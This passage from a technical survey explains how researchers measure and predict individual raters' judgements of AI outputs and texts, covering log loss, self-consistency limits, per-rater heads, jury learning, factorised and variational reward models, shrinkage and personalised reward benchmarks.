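−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

A lower log loss is better. A model that gave the secular reply a probability of 0.99 for everyone would also be 60% accurate, but its log loss would be 1.85, because it would assign a probability of only 0.01 to the replies that four people actually chose. Guessing 50-50 every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

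A model is well calibrated if the judgements to which it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The model that gives 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated for these ten raters, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. A model that gives 0.9 to each person's actual choice separates them perfectly but is underconfident, since it would be right ten times out of ten. Calibration should therefore be checked alongside the other measures, and it matters most when the probabilities themselves will be used. Sorensen and colleagues, in their work on value profiles, found that their models' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. They had trained each model on the data only once, partly to preserve calibration. They also point out that people with the same values may still answer differently, so even a full description of someone's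 values should lead to probabilities rather than certain predictions.

To find out how much a model gains from information about a rater, Sorensen and colleagues measure usable information:

I = H(Y | X, nothing) − H(Y | X, rater representation)

Here Y is the judgement, X is the output, and each H is a log loss on judgements withheld from training. The rater representation is whatever the model receives about the person, such as past ratings or a paragraph about their values. The model that gives a probability of 0.9 to each person's actual choice has a log loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the usable information is 0.673 − 0.105 = 0.568 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No representation could provide more than 0.673 nats here.

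The researchers train two copies of one language model on the same judgements, one with the rater representation added to each item and one without. The difference between the copies' log losses on the withheld judgements estimates how much usable information the representation contains. Information counts as usable only if that particular model can use it, so a paragraph about someone's faith adds nothing if the model cannot connect faith with replies about prayer. If one language model gives 0.2 nats and another gives 0.3, the difference may therefore reflect the models as much as the representations.

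Usable information can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model assigns the secular reply a probability of 0.9 for the six people who choose it and 0.55 for the other four. It still predicts "secular" for everyone and is 60% accurate, but its log loss falls to 0.383, so usable information rises by 0.290 nats. That would help a developer who wanted to know which users were most likely to dislike the standard reply.

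### New items and new raters

In a new-item test, the model predicts how people from its training data will judge outputs that were not in that data. In a new-rater test, it predicts the judgements of people who were not in the training data. A model that represents each person by an identifier can pass the first test and fail the second. It can learn that rater 7 usually favours religious replies and use this to predict rater 7's choice on a new message. But it has learned nothing about an eleventh person, so its best prediction is a 60% chance that this person will choose the secular reply.

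Which test matters depends on how the model will be used. A model that adapts a chatbot to returning users, who have already rated many replies, needs to pass the new-item test. A model that forecasts how the public will receive a reply, or tailors replies to first-time users, needs to pass the new-rater test, because almost none of those people are in the training data.

Tests on new raters vary in difficulty. Sorensen and colleagues trained on half of their raters and tested on the other half. Their predictions from past ratings or value profiles used at least two of each new person's ratings, so those results do not apply to someone who has rated nothing. In OpinionQA, one of their datasets, the raters answered the same 77 questions, so the training data included other people's answers to the test questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 87 participants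 each compared pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. The researchers kept all of a participant's judgements out of training when they tested on that person, so both the person and the queries were new.

### Comparing a person's own model with other people's

A model may score well on either test without capturing much that is specific to the individual. Most people prefer accurate and well-written replies, and a model of almost anyone's taste would predict that. Researchers can check for this by testing how well a model of one person predicts another person's judgements.

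*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on two PhD researchers who had each rated the same 2,000 machine-written research ideas. It trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings for 320 research requests. It then measured how often the model put two ideas in the same order as the researcher on 80 other requests, leaving out ties. It also tried a model trained on ratings by Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5.

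| Ratings to predict | Person's own model | Other PhD researcher's model | Model of Claude Haiku's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% |

Chance is about 50%, so most of each model's success came from tastes that the two people shared. Having their own model added 1.9 points for one person and 5.3 for the other. Claude Haiku's ratings reflected little of this shared taste, but the comparison is not quite even because the model of its ratings also received a literature review for each request. Two people are too few to show how personal such tastes generally are.

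*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a similar check on language models that were given a few of a rater's past judgements in the prompt. With eight examples, the models were 50.1% accurate on harmlessness when the examples came from the rater whose judgements they were predicting, and 46.0% accurate when the examples came from another rater. On helpfulness the figures were 52.5% and 48.3%. Across all the set-ups, the prompted models were slightly less accurate on harmlessness than a rule that always predicts each rater's most common label (49.0% against 50.2%), but more accurate on helpfulness (52.7% against 46.4%).

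Overall figures can also hide a real gain from modelling individuals, because people agree about many items and a personal model adds nothing on those. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), a study of face judgements, reports that modelling individuals improved correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04. But on pairs that the population average could not rank, the individual models identified the person's preference 56–66% of the time. Developers most need a value model for disputed items like these.

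### How often people agree with themselves

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how accurate any model can be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten of its participants after three days. They repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%).

To turn this into a limit on accuracy, suppose that a rater picks the response they favour with probability p, independently each time. The two answers agree if the rater picks the favoured response twice or the other response twice, so

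p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. The best possible model would always predict the favoured response, and would be right about 80% of the time.

A model could predict people's answers better than people repeat them, because a repeat test compares two unsteady answers, whereas a model's steady prediction is compared with only one. For rating scales, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) similarly derives that the square of the highest correlation a model can reach estimates the correlation between first and second ratings. If those ratings correlate at 0.64, a perfect model could reach 0.8.

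The 80% figure holds only if all the pairs were equally hard to decide. If people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices, but no model's expected accuracy could exceed 68%. The pairs probably did differ in difficulty, since people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". If a person's two answers to the same pair are independent, 80% is the highest accuracy possible at this repeat rate, and the true limit may be lower.

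When the independence assumption fails, the estimated limit can be too high or too low. Some people may repeat their first answer only because they remember it, which makes the estimate too high. People who change their minds between sessions lower the repeat rate, which makes the estimate too low because a model might still have predicted their first answers correctly.

Another problem is that people could answer "about the same". All 75 first answers favoured one response, so a repeat answer of "about the same" would count as a disagreement. Across the study, 18% of the judgements that passed quality checks were ties. If 18% of the repeat answers were also ties, the same 68% agreement would imply an accuracy limit of about 91% on pairs where people do choose.

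The sample is also very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for repeat agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, which puts the limit on accuracy between roughly 69% and 87%. Each person supplied several comparisons, so the real uncertainty is larger. It seems safest to treat the 80% figure as an illustration of the method.

Because the repeat rate was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it predicted 72.8% of new people's choices. By the same formula, the limit for those pairs is about 85%. Dropping the hard cases raises both the score and the limit, so 72.8% is not comparable with an accuracy measured on all pairs.

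### Larger studies of self-consistency

The larger repeat studies cover survey answers, not AI outputs. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes results for 200 people who repeated several tests after two weeks. They gave the same answer to 80% of 150 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and to 58% of 44 personality items. In five economic games, they made the same choice 53% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict standard for items with many options, and each person's two sets of personality answers still correlated at 0.71.

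*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports an average of 81.7% for over 2,000 Americans on 17 tasks, but the scoring gives partial credit for close answers. Two answers chosen at random on a five-point scale would average 60% under the same scoring.

Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's self-consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a well-known figure of 85%, for simulations of 1,052 Americans based on two-hour interviews, is such a ratio. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means the simulations got about 68% right. Similarly, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) equates 71.7% accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 data with 87.7% of the human benchmark. Such ratios make hard and easy tasks more comparable, but they can exceed 100%. In the study of 75 comparisons, a model that reached the 80% limit would score 118%.

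Self-consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. People may find it easier to judge how similar two responses are than to choose which one they prefer.

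The same person can give the same reply very different scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes PRISM participants who rated an identical reply more than once. One gave 87 and then 54 out of 100 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers were looking for inconsistencies, so these cases don't show how common such large differences are.

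*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, their new scores agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.68) better than with each rater's own earlier scores. The raters had first disagreed sharply on many of these texts. Choosing texts this way picks up slips and misreadings, which tend to disappear on a second attempt.

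Any estimate of the limit from a single such study is therefore tentative. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the limit for a dataset of emotion labels and finds that their results differ widely. It concludes only that at least about a third of the error in its evaluation is unavoidable.

### Mood, working conditions and rating habits

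Some inconsistency comes from tiredness or mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such influences. They define a rater's state as the person's internal condition while rating, including emotion and attention, as opposed to lasting traits such as beliefs. They are mainly concerned with raters who work under strain for long periods, for instance reading message after message about abuse or self-harm. These raters might come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over replies that move on to advice, and this would appear in the data as an ordinary preference.

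Random mood changes largely cancel out over many ratings, but a shift that pushes many ratings in the same direction does not. Suppose a fraction f of judgements come from raters in the altered state, and the state raises the probability of choosing response A by δ. The recorded share for A then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions does not correct it. Shared conditions also make the data less precise. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and answers within a team correlate at 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

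Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They present the whole mechanism as a hypothesis, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related but different job. Researchers with time-stamped ratings and rater identifiers could test it by checking whether a person's choices drift during a session, whether the drift follows the share of distressing messages the person has recently read, and whether many raters shift at once. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

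Repeating a test after three days can reveal the effect of a passing mood, but it will miss a lasting condition such as exhaustion, because a rater who is exhausted on both days may give the same ratings each time. A value model trained on those ratings would include the effects of exhaustion in its estimate of the person's values.

People are also consistent in how they use labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or is neutral, and who explained each answer. One person chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Given one label and its explanation, a classifier identified which of the four people had written them 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations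 from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the sentences caused the differences in how the four people wrote. They shuffled the four names within each item 5,000 times, and the real differences between people were much larger than the shuffled ones. The patterns clearly come from the people, but a fondness for "neutral" or for long explanations is not a value.

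Researchers can remove part of this influence by choosing a suitable measure. Gu and colleagues test predictions of which of two ideas the same rater scored higher, so a rater's habit of scoring everything high doesn't affect the result. Accuracy, absolute error and usable information, however, all improve when a model learns only that someone scores generously. For those measures, a sensible comparison is a rule that always predicts each rater's usual answer. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, this rule did slightly better than the prompted models on harmlessness.

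### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round of Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a public competition that shows how much current systems improve on simple rules. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on four datasets of text. None of the datasets concerns AI outputs, and probably only some of the disagreement in them comes from values.

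LeWiDi scored predictions in two ways. Soft-label scoring compares the predicted spread of answers to an item with the actual spread. Perspectivist scoring compares the prediction for each individual rater with that rater's own answer. For labels, the perspectivist score is the error rate, and for rating scales it is the absolute error divided by the range of the scale, so lower is better in both cases. These are the perspectivist results:

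| Judgement | Raters in the test | Judgements in the test | Always the most frequent answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? (yes or no) | 506 | 18,693 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| How sarcastic is this response? (1 to 6) | 860 | 3,224 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Do these questions mean the same? (−5 to 5) | 4 | 200 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? (three labels) | 4 | 199 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

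The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) won overall and had the best scores on irony and sarcasm. On sarcasm, it was off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the simple rule. On irony, it made only 27 fewer errors per thousand judgements than the rule, and no other team beat the rule by a statistically significant margin.

The gains on the last two datasets look far larger, but they come from four raters and about 50 items each. The systems were trained on 348 to 400 judgements from each rater, far more than most preference datasets contain per rater. The simple rule also predicts the same answer for everybody, so a system could improve on it just by learning which label each rater uses most.

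The best systems also beat the simple rule on all four datasets under soft-label scoring. The winning system and the runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), both predicted individual raters' judgements first and then combined them into a distribution.

Every rater in the LeWiDi test data had also appeared in training, so only the items were new, and Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure performance on new people. The irony result is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the raters were. If they were only as consistent as the formula's estimate for the ten people who repeated their comparisons, even the best possible model would get about 20% of the judgements wrong, and the winning system would have closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the simple rule's error rate and that limit.

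## Learning each rater from past ratings

A model that is given only a rater's identifier has to learn about that person from their past ratings. Researchers have stored what the model learns about each person in a separate part of the network, a short list of numbers, the prompt, or a separately trained copy of the model. The choice affects how many ratings each person has to supply and what the model can do for someone new.

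### A separate output for each rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used BERT, a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers summarising it. A classifier normally has one final layer that turns those numbers into a label. They gave each rater a separate final layer, or "head", and shared the rest of the network across all raters. Training on a judgement by rater 7 adjusts rater 7's head and the shared part, so each head also benefits from what the shared part learns about language from other raters' judgements.

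In one of their two datasets, 18 raters had checked 27,665 social media posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post and an average of about 4,800 posts per rater. In the other, 82 raters had marked emotions in Reddit comments. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, the models with separate heads matched or beat models trained on majority labels at predicting the majority label. The researchers made this prediction by taking a vote among the heads, so the comparison does not measure how well each head predicts its own rater. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among the real raters better than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty did.

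A head needs a lot of data from its rater, and a new person has no head until someone trains one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a less demanding version that groups raters who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports better results than both majority labels and individual models. A new person could in principle join the group whose judgements are similar to theirs, but only after rating some of the same items as its members.

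### A vector for each rater

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) borrowed a different approach from film recommender systems. Their system, *Jury Learning*, was an early complete attempt to predict individual raters' judgements on a large scale. They used an existing dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people had rated each comment, and most people had rated about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate head for each person.

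The system represents each rater by a vector, a list of 32 numbers that start out random and change during training. It combines this with a vector for the text, produced by a language model trained on tweets, and with vectors for the rater's groups, which are defined by traits such as gender, race, age and political affiliation. Another network learns how the three interact, for instance that a rater is lenient about swearing but strict about insults to religion. Each group vector is trained on ratings from everyone in the group, which helps when a person has few ratings. The personal vector captures how that person differs from their groups.

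Gordon and colleagues ran a new-item test on 24,545 judgements of 5,000 comments. A model with no information about the raters had a mean absolute error of 0.90 points. The error was 0.81 for a version of the system with group vectors but no personal vectors, and 0.61 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individual raters beyond their group membership.

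Some of that improvement probably reflects how strict raters are rather than what they value. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a toxicity model predicts individuals' ratings much better when it shifts all of a rater's predicted scores up or down by a single constant specific to that rater. They did not compare their system with such a model, so it is unclear how much the personal vectors add beyond that constant.

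The full system also made the errors more equal across groups:

| Raters | Error of the model without rater information | Error of the full system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

A model without rater information makes one prediction per comment, which works well for people whose ratings are close to the average. Its predictions were least accurate for Black raters and most accurate for Asian raters, with a gap of 0.29 points between the two groups. In the full system, that gap was 0.03. A small sample alone cannot explain the poor fit for Black raters, since the test included more than twice as many of them as Asian raters.

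### From predicted jurors to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues designed the system to produce group decisions. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system fills the seats at random with raters from the dataset who fit the description. It predicts each juror's score and averages the scores to get the jury's verdict. It then repeats this with many other juries that fit the same description, and reports the median verdict. (Who should have a seat is a separate question, which belongs to the section on using predicted judgements in training.)

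Suppose five such juries give average scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.0, and a score above 1 counts as toxic. The median is 0.9, so the verdict is "not toxic". The mean is 1.1, so using it would have let one unusual jury reverse the verdict. The user also learns that two of the five juries disagreed with the verdict. The median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them, such as a slang term that the language model misunderstands.

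The researchers checked the verdicts on 550 comments that ten people had rated. They averaged the system's predictions for those ten people and compared the result with the average of their actual ratings. The error was 0.27 points, versus 0.41 for the model without rater information. This matters even to someone who only wants an average rating, because the average of ten people's ratings depends a good deal on who the ten are.

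Averaging over the ten jurors reduced the error from 0.61 to 0.27. If the system's errors for the jurors had been independent, averaging would have reduced it to about 0.19. This suggests that the system often misjudged a comment in the same direction for several jurors at once.

A newcomer has no personal vector, but the system can still use any groups they state. The group-only error of 0.81 is a rough estimate of the error for newcomers. It may be too low, because the people in that test had also supplied training data, and a detailed set of group memberships can identify a person (see the next section).

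### Shared features and personal weights

A rater vector in *Jury Learning* passes through a complicated network, so nobody can easily say what its numbers mean or work out new ones for a newcomer. Several papers from 2025 use a simpler structure for personal reward models. They assume that people judge responses on the same few features but give those features different weights. If f(A) lists the features of response A, and w_u lists the weights of person u, the probability that u prefers A to B is

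P(A preferred to B by u) = sigmoid(w_u · (f(A) − f(B)))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate reward for each person.

Suppose we describe the two replies to the grieving user with only two features, practical advice and religious language. The secular reply A has one more unit of practical advice than B and one less unit of religious language, so the difference is (1, −1). A rater with weights (1.0, −0.5) likes practical advice and mildly dislikes religious language. For this rater the sum is 1.0 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 of choosing A. For a rater with weights (0.2, 1.5), who mostly wants religious language, the sum is −1.3 and the probability of choosing A is 0.21.

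The advantage is that the model has less to learn about each person. An existing reward model might describe each response with 4,096 numbers. Learning a separate weight for each number would take many ratings from every rater, but with five shared features, each rater needs only five weights. Papers call this a "low-rank" or "factorised" reward, because a large table of people and responses becomes the product of two much smaller tables. *LoRe* (2025), *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues' *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) all take this approach.

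Training finds the features and weights together, looking for those that make the recorded choices most probable. Shenfeld and colleagues found this unstable because the best features and the best weights depend on each other, and different random starting points led to models of very different quality. They therefore start by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, to the table of who chose what, and then refine the result on the recorded choices. Their method assumes training data in which several people judged each pair of responses.

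The learned features also have no fixed meaning. Every prediction stays the same if the model doubles a feature and halves everyone's weight on it, or if it mixes several features and adjusts the weights to match. A large weight on feature 2 therefore doesn't measure someone's piety, even if feature 2 is higher for religious replies. *LoRe* allows fewer of these changes by requiring each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1. That rule excludes the first rater's weight of −0.5, so a dislike of religious language would need its own feature.

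### Fitting a newcomer's weights

Once the features are fixed, finding a new person's weights is an ordinary logistic regression, one of the most familiar methods in statistics. The newcomer makes some choices, and the computer finds the weights that maximise

Σ log P(choice made) − (β/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, one choice of the religious reply would push the weights towards infinity, and the predicted probability that this person chooses such replies would approach 1. With β = 1, one choice gives weights of about (−0.34, 0.34) and a probability of 0.66 that the person would choose the religious reply again. After three such choices, the weights are about (−0.65, 0.65) and the probability is 0.78.

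These three choices leave the newcomer's weights uncertain. The newcomer's weights of (−0.65, 0.65) and the earlier rater's weights of (0.2, 1.5) give the same prediction for this kind of pair, because only the difference between the two weights matters, and it is −1.3 in both cases. But the earlier rater likes practical advice a little, while the newcomer apparently dislikes it. More pairs of the same kind can't show which set of weights fits the newcomer. A useful next question would offer a reply with more practical advice and more religious language than the other. The weights (−0.65, 0.65) predict a 50% chance of choosing it, and the weights (0.2, 1.5) predict 85%.

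Shenfeld and colleagues automate this search. After each answer they compute a matrix that records how much the person's choices have shown about every combination of features:

H = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ + β · I

Here d is the difference in features between two replies the person has compared, p is the predicted probability of choosing one of them, and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the choice was hard to predict. A comparison predicted with 95% confidence adds about a fifth as much as an evenly balanced one. The next pair of replies should differ in the direction about which H contains the least information. The researchers have a language model write two replies that differ in that direction, so they do not need to find a suitable pair in a dataset.

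They report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to fit a person's weights. In tests where language models played the users, the personal model overtook a standard reward model after five answers. When they used the fitted weights to steer GPT-4o's replies for real people, the steered replies were preferred to the default ones 67% of the time. That preference may partly reflect general improvement in the replies, not only personal fit. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* needed a few dozen comparisons for each new rater.

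One weakness of the penalty is that it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a typical person's weights. Before a newcomer has answered anything, all the weights are zero and the model predicts 50-50 for every pair, even though most people prefer accurate replies to inaccurate ones. This may be one reason the personal model needed several answers to overtake the standard one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly criticises earlier factorised methods for estimating each person's weights without using patterns that many people share. It also criticises them for producing a single set of weights with no indication of how uncertain it is.

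### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning addresses both complaints. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced the method and tested it in three simulated robot environments and on two language tasks. The method assumes that a hidden variable z describes each person's preferences. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the person's choices and produces a probability distribution over z. Another network, the decoder, scores responses given a value of z. Training raises the probability of the recorded choices and penalises the encoder when its distribution for a person moves away from a standard one shared by everybody.

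A new rater then needs no fitting, because the encoder converts their first few choices into a distribution over z. This distribution should be wide after two choices and narrower after twenty. Before the rater has made any choices, the model can use the standard distribution, so its predictions resemble those for an average person.

Using the scores to train a chatbot is harder than using them to predict choices. Choices depend only on the gap between rewards, so the model may learn rewards on very different scales for different people. If the chatbot learns from all these rewards together, people whose rewards are on larger scales have more influence. The 2024 paper deals with this by converting the rewards into a bounded score based on pairwise comparisons.

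Kim and Kim (2026) later found, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the model can learn to ignore z completely and so revert to a single reward model for everyone. The risk is greatest when each person has supplied few choices and the decoder is very flexible. Any information in z incurs the penalty, and with few choices per person it may not improve the predictions enough to offset that penalty. The failure is easy to miss because the model still predicts shared tastes well. Measuring usable information would reveal it, because a person's past choices would add almost none.

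To address this problem, Kim and Kim give each rater an imaginary opposite that makes the reverse choice on every pair. The encoder must place the rater and the opposite at mirrored positions, which it cannot do if it gives everyone the same description. They report that this reduces the problem and improves predictions.

### Pulling sparse raters towards the population

Statisticians have a much older way to handle people with little data, called shrinkage. The estimate for each person is a compromise between their own data and the population average:

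estimate = ω × (own value) + (1 − ω) × (population value), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of people's true values, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. More ratings make V smaller and ω larger. Suppose people rate replies 60 out of 100 on average, their true averages have a standard deviation of 10, and each person's single ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 20. A new rater gives their first reply 80. V is then 400, ω is 0.2, and the best estimate of their true average is 64. If their ratings still average 80 after four replies, the estimate rises to 70, and after sixteen it rises to 76.

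Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this to the scores in PRISM. He began with one reward model for everybody and converted its rewards into scores with a straight line for each rater:

score = a × reward + b

The offset b is how generously the rater scores overall, and the slope a is how strongly their scores respond to the reward. Raj fitted both for each of 1,394 raters, then shrank them towards the population values. He measured the error on withheld ratings by root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Fitting one line for everyone gave an error of 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.3, 8.6% below the single line.

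Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while the shrunk lines did better than the single line from five ratings onwards. With about three ratings, the shrunk lines did worse than the single line. Shrinkage should not do worse on average if τ² and V are known exactly, so the likely cause is that three ratings are too few to estimate a slope, an offset and their errors. Raj recommends using the population line until a person has given five ratings.

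Most of the gain has little to do with what people value. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and Raj found that this part of the gain remained after he shuffled the rewards so that they were unrelated to the replies, which means the model had mainly learned who scores generously. The method can help predict how satisfied a user will be, but not which of two replies they will prefer, because a straight line with a positive slope never changes the order of two replies. Accuracy on pairs was therefore 68.3% both with and without the personal adjustment.

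Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. People with few ratings and unusual tastes are most at risk, because the method treats their difference from the average as probable error. Raj warns that if such people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, their estimates will move towards the majority's. He recommends checking minority raters separately where unusual judgements matter.

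### Past ratings in the prompt, or an adapter for each person

A language model can also predict a person's next judgement from past judgements included in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so predictions for a new rater can begin after they have rated one item.

At the other extreme, a project can train a separate model for every rater. Gu and colleagues did this with a reward model of 27 billion parameters and about 1,600 training ratings per person. A version that needs fewer computing resources uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change the behaviour of a language model whose own parameters stay fixed.

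Chen and colleagues compared these approaches on the sentence-labelling task described in the previous section and on a second task, also with four raters, of scoring how closely two questions match in meaning (from −5 to 5). The researchers gave two small language models either 50 of a rater's past answers, a written profile summarising 50 answers, or both. They also trained an adapter for each rater:

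| What the model had to go on | Correct labels, Qwen3 (4B) | Correct labels, Llama 3.2 (3B) | Average error in score, Qwen3 | Average error in score, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code with no ratings behind it | 47.2% | 31.5% | 2.45 | 3.19 |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 33.8% | 2.48 | 4.19 |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 38.0% | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 41.2% | 1.67 | 3.39 |
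| Adapter for each rater | 63.8% | 51.2% | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| Adapter with contrast training | 62.7% | 51.2% | 1.49 | 1.47 |

The adapters predicted labels and scores best in every column. Profiles alone helped only a little with predicting labels and made Llama's score predictions worse. These profiles described how a person labels and explains. A later section covers profiles of what a person values.

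The adapters learned from several hundred judgements per rater, while the prompts contained only 50, so part of the adapters' advantage may come from having more data. The models were also small. When Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to models with 70 billion and 235 billion parameters, the gap narrowed on several measures, especially for labels and scores. The study had only four raters per task, so it cannot show how the ranking would change with thousands of people.

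The contrast training in the last row uses pairs of raters who gave the same or nearly the same answer but explained it differently, and trains the adapter to favour its own rater's explanation. This hardly affected the predicted labels and scores, but it made the explanations easier to attribute to the right rater. When another language model was asked to identify which of the four raters an output most resembled, it was right 56.0% of the time on the question-matching task for Qwen3 with contrast training, compared with 51.2% without it.

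Adapters are the least convenient option for new people, because each newcomer needs enough ratings to train one and storage grows with every person. Chen and colleagues tried a single adapter for all raters, with a code in the prompt to show whose answer to produce, but it distinguished the raters much less well. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the adjustment for person i is B × W_i. Everyone shares the matrix B, and only W_i is personal. This applies the idea of shared features to the model's parameters instead of its output.

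### People who have rated nothing

When a person has rated nothing, a model can use only the population average or other information about that person. *Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), contains 2,830 users with one question each and no past ratings. No reward model exceeded 75.94% accuracy at picking the answer that suits the user. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did best.

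An earlier dataset, LaMP-QA, supplied a short, human-validated list of the points each user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a "correct" answer to cover those points and an "incorrect" answer to avoid them. Five hired raters checked the answers against the lists, and the researchers had the unsatisfactory ones rewritten. Because the users did not choose the correct answers themselves, the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise the answer that meets a user's stated needs, which may not be the one the user would have picked.

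Ma and colleagues obtained the 75.94% without showing the models anything about the user, because standard reward models do not expect such information. A model could succeed only where the user's wishes matched what makes an answer good for most people, so the figure should also not be read as a limit on personalisation. Gemini 3 Flash was 98–99% accurate when given the list of points. The gap shows how much the missing information matters, but not how well models can infer it.

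The two answers in each pair may differ in general quality or style, although Ma and colleagues argue that they differ only in how well they suit the user. In their data, raters scored the correct answers at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the incorrect ones at 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" told correct from incorrect answers 61–65% of the time. These differences may explain some of the models' success without user information.

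The researchers also tried giving the models up to ten of the user's earlier posts. Adding these to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Using an extra model to first turn the posts into a list of the user's likely wishes restored the accuracy and often improved on it. The researchers also trained personal reward models on other users' data, including a version of variational preference learning that they adapted to use posts instead of past choices. The posts improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but lowered it in most comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter one. The best of these trained models scored 71.2% on one of the three subject areas without using the posts.

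## What demographic information adds

A developer who has no ratings from a new user may still know that person's age, gender, race or education. Researchers have used such attributes in two ways. In demographic prompting, they tell a language model to judge a text as, say, a 62-year-old Black woman with a college degree would. This method involves no training on ratings, so the model relies on what its training text contained about such people. In the second approach, researchers train a model on ratings labelled with each rater's attributes, so that it can learn how groups differ.

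### A test with 2,614 raters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which Americans had rated how intimate or how positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, and how safe a chatbot's responses were (the DICES-350 data). Altogether, 2,614 raters made 147,297 judgements of 21,632 texts. Most gave 40 to 50 judgements each, but the 104 safety raters gave about 350 each.

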